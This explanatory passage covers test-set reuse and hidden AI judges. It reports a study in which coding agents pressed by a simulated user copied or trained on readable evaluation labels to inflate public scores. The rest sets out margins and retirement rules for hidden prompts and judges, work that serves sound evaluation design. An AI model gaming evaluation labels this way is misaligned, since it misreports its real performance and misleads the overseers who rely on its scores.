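Blum and Hardt found similar resilience in a photo-quality competition on the platform Kaggle, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Participants saw their scores on 3,600 test items, and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. The top 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the visible leaderboard than on the private one. Overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference was within normal chance variation. However, Dwork and colleagues report in their 2014 paper that comparing Kaggle's reused and final test sets frequently reveals significant overfitting.

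All of this evidence comes from people who could not read the hidden labels. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents do when they can read the evaluation labels. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle and other datasets. In each task, the agent gets training data and a labelled public evaluation set, but cannot access a private set. After every round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task.

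Agents exploited the public labels in 403 of the 1,326 runs according to the paper's results, or 462 according to its conclusion. Some copied the labels into their submissions and others trained on them. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs, and Chen and colleagues' project page gives 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. More capable agents generally exploited more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In one task, which asked for the positions of characters in old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect public score and a private score of zero. The counts rely on GPT-5.4 as a judge, which agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time and missed exploitation more often than it falsely reported it.

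Pressure from the user made exploitation start earlier, but harsher messages didn't always bring it earlier still. It first appeared in round 20 on average with mild requests, round 4 with insistent ones and round 12 with openly hostile ones, though each setting had only 12 runs. Telling agents to treat the labels as a held-out test reduced the number of runs with exploitation from 12 to 9. Explicitly forbidding any use of the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one.

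The study shows how quickly a verifier fails when its secrecy depends on an instruction. It doesn't measure slow leakage, since an agent that can open the answer file doesn't need to infer its contents from scores. The private scores remained informative because neither the agents nor the simulated user ever received them. The agents' weights also stayed fixed, so reinforcement learning couldn't strengthen the habit.

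### A budget for a hidden judge

The table shows the error margins guaranteed at 95% confidence for different ways of using 1,000 hidden prompts. These margins cover only sampling error, and the benchmark evidence suggests that typical errors are smaller.

| How designers use the 1,000 prompts | Margin |
|---|---|
| One score | 0.04 |
| Exact scores for 100 policies chosen in advance | 0.06 |
| 100 adaptive audits, with retirement after the third failure | 0.09 |
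| Exact scores for 100 policies in four rounds, with 250 new prompts each round | 0.13 |
| 100 adaptive audits with no limit on failures | 0.19 |
| 100 adaptive entries in the Ladder (best score only) | 0.33 |
| Exact scores for 100 adaptive policies | 0.59 |

The easiest way to limit wear on the hidden judge is to save every checkpoint and consult the judge only after the run ends. Its scores can't have influenced any of the checkpoints, so they all count as chosen in advance. Designers who need to monitor a run in progress can use the training judge and a separate development set, and get only a pass or fail from the hidden judge.

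The four-round plan is a sensible default for a project that redesigns its reward several times. In each round, designers can see exact scores for 25 policies, then open a new set of 250 prompts. Reducing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take about 1,660 prompts per round. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also recommends changing test sets between rounds of benchmark competitions and using the old ones as validation sets for development.

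Designers should retire a set of prompts at the end of its round or after its third failed audit. They should retire it immediately if anyone designing the reward reads it, or if its verdicts enter the training data. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, built a system that enforces such a limit. Developers say in advance how many versions they will test, and the system calculates how many examples the test set needs. Once they have tested that many versions, the system requests a new test set and can release the old one to them.

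Hubis and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples developers would need to test ten versions to within 1 point at 99% confidence. Using a fresh set for every version would take 380,000 labels. Reusing one set and reporting only which of five bands each result falls in would take 108,000, and reporting only the worst band so far would take 66,000. If no result influenced a later version, 38,000 would be enough. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a 10-point margin would take a hundredth as many in each case.

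New prompts are fairly cheap because a judge doesn't need a human label for each one. Scoring 25 policies on 250 prompts means marking 6,250 answers, which would cost about $3.40 at the price Liu and colleagues paid for DeepSeek's verdicts on medical answers. A panel of frontier models would cost more.

Replacing the judge itself takes more work, because experts have to check the new one on answers from the current policy. Measuring its false-positive rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 740 wrong answers. If an expert needs five minutes to confirm that each is wrong, that is more than 60 hours of work, plus the time spent on correct answers. The old and new judges should also score the same saved checkpoints, so that designers don't mistake a stricter judge for a worse policy.

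No theorem gives the number of selections after which a judge needs replacing, because that depends on the judge's systematic errors. Designers can watch for wear by having experts review a random sample of the answers the judge accepts from each policy they keep. If the share of bad answers rises from one generation to the next, selection may be favouring the judge's mistakes, and new prompts will not help. Designers should also replace any judge whose scores have been used as a reward or to train another judge. The old judge can then join the training panel, but its successor needs different weaknesses, and capable judges that meet this requirement are harder to find than new prompts.
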